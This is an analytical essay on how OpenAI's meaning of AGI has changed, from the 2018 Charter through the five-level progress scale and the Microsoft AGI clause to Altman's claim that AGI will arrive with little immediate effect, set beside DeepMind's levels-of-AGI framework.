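# How OpenAI has changed what it means by AGI

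## What OpenAI first meant by AGI, and what depended on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a broad range of intellectual work at or above human level, though researchers have never agreed on one definition. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and in April 2018 it published a Charter that put AGI at the centre of its mission. OpenAI's leaders treated the arrival of AGI as an event that a responsible body could recognise and after which some of the company's duties and contracts would change.

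Eight years later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this account at length from Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) adds that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to judge whether Astra qualified. He was giving his own opinion, not announcing a formal decision by OpenAI, under its rules or contracts, that it had reached AGI.

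### The Charter definition, part by part

In its Charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has four parts, and the Charter doesn't say how to measure them. It has outlasted everything that depended on it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the text unchanged since at least March 2019, and it was still in the Charter when Astra came out.

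A system is more autonomous the less a person has to do while it works. One would measure this by how often someone steps in, how long the system can run between interventions, and who notices when something has gone wrong. A chatbot that drafts an excellent contract is not highly autonomous if a lawyer then has to check, correct and file it. "Highly" has no set threshold, and could mean working unsupervised for an afternoon or a year. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats autonomy as one half of the definition and breadth as the other, and judges that Astra went further on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. Its evidence includes OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, on which Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

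But those figures compare models with each other, so they don't show whether a model can "outperform humans". Testing that would require people to do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the result would depend on which people were chosen. A system might beat a random member of the public at tax returns but lose to an ordinary accountant. The result would also depend on what counts as winning. Slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price would lose a blind comparison of quality but win most of the market. The accountant may also be using AI by now, which would make her harder to beat than she was in 2018.

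"Most" presumably means more than half, but whether a system passes that threshold depends on what one counts. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom sixty earn 1 unit each and forty earn 2, for a total wage bill of 140. A system that beats all sixty of the lower-paid workers at their jobs, and none of the others, outperforms humans at 60 per cent of jobs but only 43 per cent of work by value. Counting tasks instead of jobs could give another figure.

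The last part of the definition, "economically valuable work", seems to mean work that people are paid to do. That excludes unpaid care but includes plumbing, nursing and lorry driving, because the Charter doesn't limit the definition to desk work. Many later discussions of AGI assume that limit without stating it. The work people are paid for also changes over time. People once earned a living doing arithmetic by hand, but employers stopped paying for it once machines did it cheaply. A system that took over half of today's paid work might therefore account for a much smaller share of paid work ten years later, and the Charter doesn't specify which year's work to count.

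The closest OpenAI has come to measuring this part is GDPval, a test published in September 2025 that covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical commentary, points out that GDPval grades one-shot tasks, which fall well short of jobs that people hold for months. Both that commentary and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* report that OpenAI left GDPval out of the Astra launch materials. The omission proves nothing about Astra, but it left readers without the OpenAI figure closest to the company's own definition of AGI.

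Tech Trenches argues that the Charter definition could be checked "because it pointed at payroll". This seems about half right. A statistician could tell from the wording where to look, which isn't true of most definitions of AGI. But she would have to decide for herself how much autonomy to require, how to compare the system with humans, what to count and which base year to use, so two honest statisticians could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

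### The looser wording of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI began to use a second definition of AGI alongside the first. *Planning for AGI and beyond* restates the company's mission and defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the same phrase in its mission statement. The phrase may have seemed a harmless paraphrase, since The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) had summed up the new Charter as a wish to make machines smarter than people.

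The 2023 definition, however, sets a different test. It doesn't mention autonomy, work or economic value, and it drops the word "most". It instead compares how smart AI systems and humans are, but there is no agreed unit for smartness, and "generally" can mean either "across the board" or "as a rule".

Astra shows how much the two definitions can differ. Someone who thinks being smart means solving hard and unfamiliar problems could reasonably call it smarter than most people, and so argue that it meets the 2023 definition. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Business Standard reports that it also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize test that puts an AI into small game-like worlds it has never seen, without instructions, and that it used fewer moves than the typical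 human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

Astra looks much weaker under the Charter definition. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete workflows of several steps. If those scores are a fair guide to paid work in general, Astra is not highly autonomous at most of it. It could therefore count as AGI in 2023 terms but not in 2018 terms.

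Both halves of that verdict are uncertain. The office scores have no human score to compare them with, and human office workers might not reach 100 per cent either. The 99.9 per cent depended on a particular harness, the software that gives a model its task and manages its memory and tools during a test. This harness let Astra keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard test erases that reasoning after every move so that different companies' models can be compared on equal terms, and there Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize said that the result was not proof of AGI, because the test's worlds are closed and follow rules in a way that the real world does not.

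Conversely, a group of specialized programs could arguably meet the Charter definition without meeting the 2023 one. One program might do bookkeeping better than any bookkeeper, another might drive, another might write software, and so on until together they did the work that accounts for most wages. The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so it arguably covers the group. The 2023 definition would not be met, because no single program would be generally smarter than a person.

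### What depended on the threshold

OpenAI attached three commitments to AGI, and they did not all need a sharp line to the same degree.

OpenAI's mission depended least on how it defined AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest), and says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do the same. In 2019, when it needed more capital than donations could bring in, it set up a for-profit arm called OpenAI LP. On its page about the new company, OpenAI wrote that the company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter, under the control of the nonprofit's board, and that it hoped the arrangement would work "until our mission is complete". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes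 the Charter definition as part of its case that OpenAI had put its competitive and financial goals below a charitable purpose.

OpenAI can try to spread the benefits of AGI without naming the day it arrives, and this mission survived the later restructuring more or less intact. When OpenAI completed a recapitalization in October 2025, Taylor (2025), the board chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control and now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", so he still treated AGI as a future event worth preparing for. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit OpenAI Group have the same mission.

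The Charter's second commitment is unusual for a company. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

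This promise does need a definition of AGI, because "success" means building it. Under a looser definition, a rival would come within two years of AGI sooner. Someone must also decide whether the rival is value-aligned and estimate its chances, and the Charter does not say who. The promise covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does, so it would end if OpenAI formally declared that it had reached AGI.

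OpenAI's later descriptions of the promise are milder. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it is a clause about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", listed with two other safeguards, a cap on what shareholders could earn and a nonprofit able to override the for-profit's interests. *Our principles*, which chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026, predicts periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. It does not commit the company to stand aside for a rival. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the new text with the 2018 Charter and found it more political and more concerned with the present. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* observed the same week that the exact definition of AGI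 had blurred over time.

The third commitment gave the line between AGI and earlier systems legal force. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the nonprofit's directors would determine when the company had attained AGI. The definition given there is nearly the Charter's, but it refers to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular, which would rule out the collection of specialist programs imagined above. The board still held the power to decide in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Once the board decided that a system was AGI, Microsoft's licences would not cover it, because they covered only what came before AGI. This provision of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, called the AGI clause, ended in April 2026.

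VentureBeat asked what it means for half a dozen people to decide, for OpenAI and in effect for the world, whether AGI has been reached. If somebody has to decide, directors who owe their duty to the mission are a better choice than investors who would lose money if the answer were yes. But the directors also had interests at stake. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI's most valuable technology from its largest partner's licences, and it would also have angered that partner, which supplied OpenAI's computing power. A published test would have been some protection against these pressures, but the wording VentureBeat quotes gives the board only a definition of AGI, with no way to measure it.

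But *Planning for AGI and beyond* also describes the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If that is right, and it probably is, the board had to identify a threshold in a gradual progression with no clear dividing line.

### Checkable claims

It is hard to hold anyone to a statement about AGI, so it helps to have a standard for such statements. A claim is checkable if it specifies what must be true, by when, and who or what decides whether it is, so that an outsider could find the claim false.

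The forecast "AI will soon master ARC-AGI-3" can't be proved wrong, because "soon" sets no deadline and "master" sets no score. A better version is "By 31 December 2026 an AI system will score at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize", which gives a date, a score and a judge. But it doesn't specify a harness, and Astra's two scores would make it true on one and false on the other. It also needs the words "on the standard test", so that an outsider can look up the result on that date and tell whether the forecaster was wrong. At Astra's launch, the forecast with those words had not yet come true, and people were already arguing over the vaguer version.

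By this standard, the Charter definition gives only a rough account of what must be true. The Charter sets no date, and OpenAI says there that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". For some years the board was to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so outsiders could at least have learned its decision, though they could not have shown it was wrong.

The promise to stop and assist is harder to test, even though it includes a probability and a time period. The trigger is only an example of what "might be" typical, and a single outcome cannot refute a probability. If a rival with a supposed 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years fails to do so, the estimate may still have been sound. A rival that thought it had met the condition would also have had to persuade OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to put the chance below 50 per cent.

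## The five-level scale of progress toward AGI, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI but gives no way to measure progress toward it. In July 2024 the company's leaders showed staff a five-level scale for tracking that progress, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI presented the five-level scale to staff at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported the meeting two days later, in a story that ran as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) and that TechCentral republished in full. OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders had put together the levels, which they considered a work in progress and might adjust over time. They planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board, and to share the scale with investors and other outsiders. They told staff that OpenAI was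 at Level 1 but "on the cusp" of Level 2.

Bloomberg attributes its account of the meeting, and of where OpenAI placed itself on the scale, to an OpenAI spokesman, though some early coverage treated the story as a leak. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* (2024) attributed it to unnamed sources and warned that OpenAI had not confirmed the levels. Only one detail in Bloomberg's report comes from an anonymous source, who said that at the same meeting OpenAI's leaders demonstrated a research project based on GPT-4 that they thought showed new skills close to human reasoning. The spokesman replied that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities.

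The levels exist in three versions. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the very short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Bloomberg's own story describes the levels more fully. Altman then went through them in a November 2024 interview with Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ochtarcus' *How To Build The Future* transcribes the interview.

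| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's story | Altman, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Conversational language | Can converse with people | Chatbots |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools | Reasoners, reached with o1 |
| 3. Agents | Can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user | Longer tasks, asking people for help when needed, working together |
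| 4. Innovators | Can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations | Like a scientist who works out a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period |
| 5. Organizations | Can do the work of an organization | Can do the work of an organization | Level 4 at the scale of a whole company |

The short wordings are much easier to satisfy than the long ones. A program that books a restaurant table takes an action, but it does not work for days on its user's behalf. A good search engine can aid in invention without inventing anything. Whether OpenAI has reached Level 3 or Level 4 therefore depends heavily on which wording is used.

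### What would show that a level had been reached

None of the three versions includes a test, so an outsider has to supply one.

Level 1 is easy to test by letting strangers talk to the system about whatever they like and seeing whether the replies make sense. OpenAI claimed this level in July 2024, and Tom's Guide dates the achievement to the first ChatGPT, which was already very different to talk to from Siri or Alexa. The test doesn't need to establish whether people mistake the system for a person, which is what Alan Turing's imitation game measures. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper with a rival scale, points out that the game often shows how easy people are to fool.

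To test for Level 2, one could write a few hundred new problems from many fields and give them to both the system and people with doctorates who have no books, calculators or internet connection. The results would depend heavily on the choice of fields. A chemist should do well at chemistry but no better than anyone else at contract law, so a system that was decent at everything could have the highest total score and still lose to each expert in her own subject.

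The ban on tools also matters because the chemist, like the accountant who uses AI, is harder to beat at work, where she can look things up and run software. Morris and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which they would compare with drivers who have electronic safety aids. A system could pass Level 2 as Bloomberg describes it and still be worse than the chemist at her job.

Altman claimed in the November 2024 interview that OpenAI had reached Level 2, saying, "We think we got there earlier this year with the o1 release." The o1 model works through a problem in steps before it answers. Altman had also called it very smart at closed, well-defined tasks in certain areas, which is much narrower than human-level problem-solving, and he cited no comparison with people when he claimed the level. The Decoder had reported in July that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology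 officer, expected doctorate-level AI in about a year and a half. Altman's claim came four months after the staff meeting. Either progress had been much faster than Murati expected or, as seems more likely, "basic problem-solving" was a lower standard than the one she had in mind.

Soon afterwards, in January 2025, Altman told Bloomberg that a newer OpenAI model had scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, an earlier test from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, who had set 85 per cent as a pass. This evidence was easier to check because outsiders had set the test and the pass mark. The headline of PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* wrongly described the result as passing an "AGI threshold", when 85 per cent was the pass mark for one set of reasoning puzzles. The score supports a claim to Level 2 better than o1's reputation did, though it is still little evidence of ability in chemistry or contract law.

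Altman expected Level 3 to come sooner than most people thought. One could test for it by giving a system jobs that take a competent assistant several days, such as organizing a small conference, and counting how many it finishes and how often a person has to step in. But Altman treats asking for help as part of the skill, so a useful test would count appropriate questions, such as which of two hotels the client prefers, separately from mistakes that a person has to catch, such as booking the wrong month.

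By the document's wording, agents had arrived by 2025. OpenAI released several products as agents that year, including Operator, which used a web browser for its user. Rivals had similar products earlier. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* cited the computer-use feature of Anthropic's Claude and a rumoured Google product as very early examples. These products show that a model can click and type for someone, but not that it can keep working for days.

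The best evidence on the stricter wording comes from OpenAI itself, in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks on which they had spent four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, and four to eight hours is one working day at most. The agents were also working for OpenAI's own researchers, who presumably know better than most people how to use them. Some of the interventions may have been answers to sensible questions, which Altman would count in the agents' favour. Even so, the figure falls well short of showing that agents can work alone for several days.

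In 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicted that reliable agents would not arrive until GPT-6, The Decoder reported that year. GPT-6 Astra came out in the same month as OpenAI's figures. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* advertised "always-on agents built to handle everything". That description is close to Level 3, but it comes from a product announcement, not a test result.

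Level 4 needs a different sort of evidence, which must include a new result, confirmation by outside experts, and a record of what the people involved contributed. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an AI made the discovery or a scientist made it with an AI's help. Altman had told people that the jump from Level 3 to Level 4 would be much harder than the previous one and would need some medium-sized or larger new ideas. By November 2024 he was less sure. At a hackathon for o1, a start-up that makes design software had built a system that repeatedly revised an aircraft wing section, taking it from a shape that would not fly to one with competitive lift. Tan thought this sounded like Level 4. Altman said that this and a few other demonstrations had convinced him that people could get "a huge amount of innovation" out of existing models by using them creatively.

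The wing section is weak evidence that AI has become an innovator. "Competitive" means about as good as existing designs, and the start-up had already built the engineering software that the model operated. But the example does suggest that AI need not reach the levels in order. If a model that couldn't yet work alone for a day could help to design a wing, then it could "aid in invention" (level four) before it could work for "several days" (level three).

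Altman called Level 5 "slightly amorphous", and it is, because an organization may be a two-person translation agency or a hospital. A test would have to specify which, and run for a year or so, since many firms that look healthy in their first month don't last. Morris and colleagues describe a similar test proposed by Suleyman, in which an AI gets 100,000 dollars and tries to turn it into a million over several months. The test has a rough deadline, and the bank balance would show whether the AI had passed. Morris and colleagues object that rewarding an AI for profit alone could teach it harmful ways of making money. An AI could also pass with a lucky bet on shares.

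### Where AGI would go on the scale

AGI does not appear on the scale. Goldman (2024) noted this in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, the day after Bloomberg's report, and asked whether OpenAI would announce AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 when an AI helped to cure cancer, or at some Level 6 that it hadn't mentioned. She also couldn't find a place for superintelligence.

Other readers decided for themselves which level counted as AGI, and they disagreed. The Decoder matched the Charter definition to Level 5. Tom's Guide also put AGI at Level 5, although its headline described the five levels as steps to superintelligence. The same article embedded a social media post that put AGI at Level 2, on the grounds that a reasoner would have a baseline IQ of 100.

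Level 5 doesn't fit the Charter definition very well, although it looks like the natural choice. A system that ran a translation agency from end to end without staff would do the work of an organization, as Level 5 requires, but translation is a tiny part of the economy, so the system wouldn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that beat individual bookkeepers, programmers, lawyers and so on at their separate jobs, but lost track when it had to coordinate a hundred of those jobs, might meet the Charter definition without reaching Level 5.

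In a January 2025 interview, Altman called AGI a "very sloppy term" and said of the five levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of where OpenAI stood and how it was progressing than asking whether something is or isn't AGI.

His claim holds up fairly well. For Level 1, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGIs because they could discuss and do so many different things. Altman himself has said that many people would have accepted systems like GPT-4 as AGI ten years earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*. The social media post covers Level 2. For Level 3, Suleyman used a different name, "artificial capable intelligence", for AI that can complete complex, multi-step tasks in the open world, but Morris and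 colleagues list his idea among other definitions of AGI. At Level 4, a cure for cancer would persuade many people. Tom's Guide and The Decoder cover Level 5.

Goldman suspected that OpenAI had left AGI out of the scale on purpose. She suggested that the word alarms people, and that a company on the verge of Level 2 seems neither to lag behind its rivals nor to be racing ahead. She also noted that a declaration of AGI by the board would limit Microsoft's licences. On this reading, the scale let OpenAI report steady progress while saving the valuable announcement of AGI for later. She had no direct evidence of that motive, and Altman's explanation accounts for the omission just as well. He said that AGI had become a "badly overloaded word" and that the levels were a best guess at the order of events. Whatever the motive, OpenAI could now tell investors it had gone up a level without saying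 whether it was any nearer to formally declaring AGI.

### How Google DeepMind graded the same systems

Morris and colleagues had published their scale in November 2023, eight months before OpenAI's meeting. It also has five levels above zero, and Bloomberg mentioned the two together, but it works differently. OpenAI's levels describe kinds of activity. DeepMind's levels compare a system's performance with that of people who have the relevant skill:

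- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Systems are also graded on generality. A "narrow" system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a "general" system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To earn a general rating at a given performance level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at only a few doesn't raise its rating.

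Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", Level 1 on their scale, because it was Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's leaders also placed their technology at Level 1 of their own scale, because ChatGPT could hold a conversation but could not yet reason as well as a person with a doctorate.

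OpenAI's and DeepMind's scales can rate the same system differently as it improves. Suppose there are ten cognitive tasks, and the 2023 chatbot matches the median skilled adult at two of them. Its successor can reason and reaches the 90th percentile in mathematics, physics and difficult programming, but remains below the median at the other five. OpenAI would have a good case for moving it up to Level 2. On DeepMind's scale it would stay at Emerging, because it is Competent or better at only five of the ten tasks and the Competent level requires most of them.

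If it improved at one more task, it would reach Competent AGI, provided that "most" means more than half. Morris and colleagues aren't consistent about this, because in a footnote they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100, and by that standard even eight tasks out of ten might not be enough. They also decline to list the tasks, because they think a wider range of people should choose them and the list would have to keep growing. So nobody can look up a system's official grade. But a critic can still disprove a claim that a system has reached a level. Morris and colleagues write that the critic need only find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do well enough. OpenAI's scale has no test this definite.

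AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits OpenAI's levels even less well. By the document's wording it belongs at Level 4 because it has aided discovery, but it can't hold a conversation, which is Level 1. Morris and colleagues can easily classify it as "Superhuman Narrow AI", because it does one thing better than any scientist.

The DeepMind paper also rates autonomy on a separate scale from ability, running from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent", which is fully autonomous. Axios overlooked this scale when it reported that neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's five levels allowed for AI that acts without human direction. The paper separates the two because a developer may choose to keep a very able system under close supervision, for safety or because users prefer it. OpenAI's scale can't record this choice because its levels measure different things at different points.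 Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 takes better problem-solving, from 2 to 3 more independence, and from 4 to 5 a larger scale of operation.

Morris and colleagues also placed the Charter definition at Virtuoso AGI on their own scale, which requires 99th-percentile performance. This is stricter than the Charter's wording requires, since a system could "outperform humans" by beating the median worker. Because OpenAI had closed its robotics division in 2021, they doubted that it meant to include physical work, so their reading is less demanding about breadth than the text.

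### The unpublished paper

In June 2025, reports emerged of an unpublished OpenAI research paper about levels of AGI. TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* calls the paper "Five Levels of AGI" and describes it as confidential and a source of friction in OpenAI's talks with Microsoft, whose partnership with the company was worth $13 billion. The dispute concerned the AGI clause.

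Such a paper could get in the way of a declaration because the clause required a yes-or-no answer, while dividing general ability into five levels implies that there is no single moment at which AI becomes AGI. TMCnet notes that the framework challenged all-or-nothing definitions. If OpenAI had declared AGI with a system at the second or third level, Microsoft's lawyers could have pointed to the higher levels in OpenAI's own research and asked why the company had stopped there. The paper might also have helped OpenAI by giving the board a firmer basis for a decision than the Charter. We can only guess which of these effects worried the negotiators more.

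TMCnet's account is second-hand and hedged with "reportedly", but it is reasonable evidence that a paper existed and came up in the talks. It doesn't establish why OpenAI kept the paper back, and companies leave research unpublished for many ordinary reasons. It also doesn't establish that the paper's levels were the ones staff saw in July 2024. The number five is weak evidence that they were the same, since DeepMind had five levels too. If OpenAI had published the paper, outsiders could have checked whether it contained the tests that the scale lacked.

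### Whether OpenAI still used the scale in 2026

OpenAI's leaders seem to have largely stopped using the scale in public by 2026, although it may have survived inside the company. Brockman described progress differently in April 2026, when he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI was moving on from benchmarks and "almost cerebral demonstrations of capability", and that it had to see how people used the technology in real work to develop it further. He was also confident that text models would lead to AGI.

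By September OpenAI was reporting counts of what its agents did. Besides the figure for human interventions, Fortune reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated research intern, its name for a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. This would fit somewhere around Level 3, but it is defined more narrowly than any level on the scale.

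On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay by Altman and Brockman proposing that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI favoured using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations rather than the five levels. The company called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity results over time, even though competitors could learn from them. Unlike the five levels, perplexity is a number that can be plotted from one model to the next. But a low score doesn't show whether a model can be left alone for several days or do the work of an organization.

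## The claim that AGI will arrive with little immediate effect, 2024 to 2025

Six months before OpenAI's leaders showed staff the five-level scale, Altman began telling audiences that AGI would change the world less than people expected. In February 2023, he had described much larger potential effects. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AGI could help to "elevate humanity" by "turbocharging the global economy" and by helping scientists make discoveries, and that OpenAI expected powerful AI to make the world progress much faster, although he wanted people to adjust gradually.

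### What Altman said, from Davos to a16z

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman said in a conversation organized by Bloomberg that AGI might come in the "reasonably close-ish future". He added that it "will change the world much less than we all think" and would also change jobs much less than expected (CNBC Africa; VentureBeat). In another session that week, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he predicted that the world would "freak out for two weeks" and then people would go back to "human things". He expected people to keep making decisions in their jobs, but at a higher level of abstraction, more like his own work of deciding what to do and getting others to do it (World Economic Forum, 2024).

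Only days earlier, however, Altman had told Bill Gates that he worried about how quickly society would have to adapt, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*. He raised the same worry in a talk at Stanford, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024). These remarks are compatible with what he said at Davos if little happens when AGI arrives and a great deal happens in the years afterwards, though he didn't put it that way at Davos.

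In a 20VC podcast interview released on 4 November 2024, Altman imagined people saying in five years' time that "the AGI moment came and went" (about 37 minutes in). Technology would be improving at a "totally crazy" pace while society changed "surprisingly little". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* reports that he compared this to the Turing test, which people once thought computers would not pass, and which made little difference when they did. He still expected radical change in the long run.

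A month later, on 4 December, Altman made the argument in full at the New York Times's DealBook Summit, whose official recording is *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024). Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* quotes his guess that OpenAI would reach AGI "sooner than most people in the world think" and that it would "matter much less". Altman said economic disruption would take longer than people thought because "there's a lot of inertia in society". He also said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment", because there is a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

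Altman was still saying much the same in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* (2025), an episode of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, The a16z Show, dated 8 October 2025. When a host asks, in a16z's transcript, whether people should be less convinced that AGI is near, he replies, "AGI will come. It'll go whooshing by," and adds that the world will change less than "the impossible amount that you would think it should". He says this is because people and societies are far more adaptable than he had thought. By December, Windows Central reports, he was suggesting that AGI might already have whooshed by.

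### Three claims that don't depend on each other

Altman claimed that AGI is near, that the economy and its institutions adapt slowly, and that the serious dangers will come later, with superintelligence. He often made these claims together, but each needs its own evidence.

According to Heath, Altman had hinted that AGI could come as soon as 2025 and on existing hardware. Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Even if he was right about the research, it doesn't follow that people will use AGI quickly. If anything, an early arrival makes the rest of the argument less reassuring, because schools, courts and employers would have had less time to prepare.

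The pace of institutional change depends on customers, managers and regulators, so an economist who thinks AGI is thirty years away could fully agree with Altman that institutions are slow.

When a system becomes dangerous depends on what it can do and who has access to it. Slow adoption offers little protection, because the damage from misuse depends on the quickest users. The average firm may take ten years to reorganize around a new technology, but criminals can start using it sooner because they don't have to go through a corporate purchasing process.

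The Turing test comparison supports only a small part of this claim. It shows that people can stop marvelling at a milestone within a couple of weeks, but people also got used to smartphones quickly, and smartphones changed daily life a great deal. There is more reason to expect consequences from AGI as the Charter defines it, because it must be better than people at most paid work, while passing for a person in conversation doesn't involve doing anyone's job.

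### Could AGI in the Charter's sense change little?

AGI could arrive with little immediate effect if employers were slow to use it. Suppose the paid work in an economy is worth 100 units a year, and a new system does 60 units' worth of it better than people can. Because that is more than half, the system meets the "most economically valuable work" part of the Charter definition. In the first year employers hand over only 5 per cent of the work the system could do, and that share doubles every year. Now suppose there is also a much weaker system that is better than people at only 10 units' worth of work, and its makers call it AGI too.

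| Year | Share of suitable work handed over | Work done by the 60-unit system | Work done by the 10-unit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 units | 0.5 units |
| 2 | 10% | 6 units | 1 unit |
| 3 | 20% | 12 units | 2 units |
| 4 | 40% | 24 units | 4 units |
| 5 | 80% | 48 units | 8 units |

The stronger system does 3 per cent of paid work in its first year, which most people would barely notice, and nearly half in its fifth. Heath reports that Altman made a similar forecast at DealBook, saying that perhaps little would change for a year or two and a great deal might change after that.

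So a quiet first year is compatible with AGI in the Charter's sense, but also with "AGI" having come to mean something weaker. If employers adopted the weaker system faster, giving it 30 per cent of the suitable work at once, it too would do 3 units in its first year. An observer who knew only that 3 per cent of work had moved to AI couldn't tell which system was in use. She would need to know separately how much the system could do and how much of that employers were using.

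Heath thought the word had become weaker. He wrote that what OpenAI's leaders used to call AGI "now seems to be called 'superintelligence'", and that The Verge had heard of a plan to combine OpenAI's language models and declare the result AGI. He also noted that OpenAI stood to gain, because the AGI clause depended on a declaration of AGI, not of superintelligence. OpenAI did have that motive, but it doesn't show what Altman meant. Altman gave no definition in the remarks that Heath quotes, and at Davos he had said he didn't think "anybody agrees anymore what AGI means". The notes to the DealBook recording describe AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, which is a stronger definition than the Charter's, but that wording is the podcast's, not Altman's.

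In the a16z interview, by contrast, Altman said that his personal equivalent of the Turing test was AI doing science, which he called "a real change to the world", and that he expected models to be making important discoveries within two years. He also said that AGI would bring no singularity, meaning a sudden break after which life becomes unrecognizable, even if it was doing "kind of crazy research". He seems to have had a capable system in mind. He argued that people cope well with large changes, which differs from the claim at Davos that the changes will be small.

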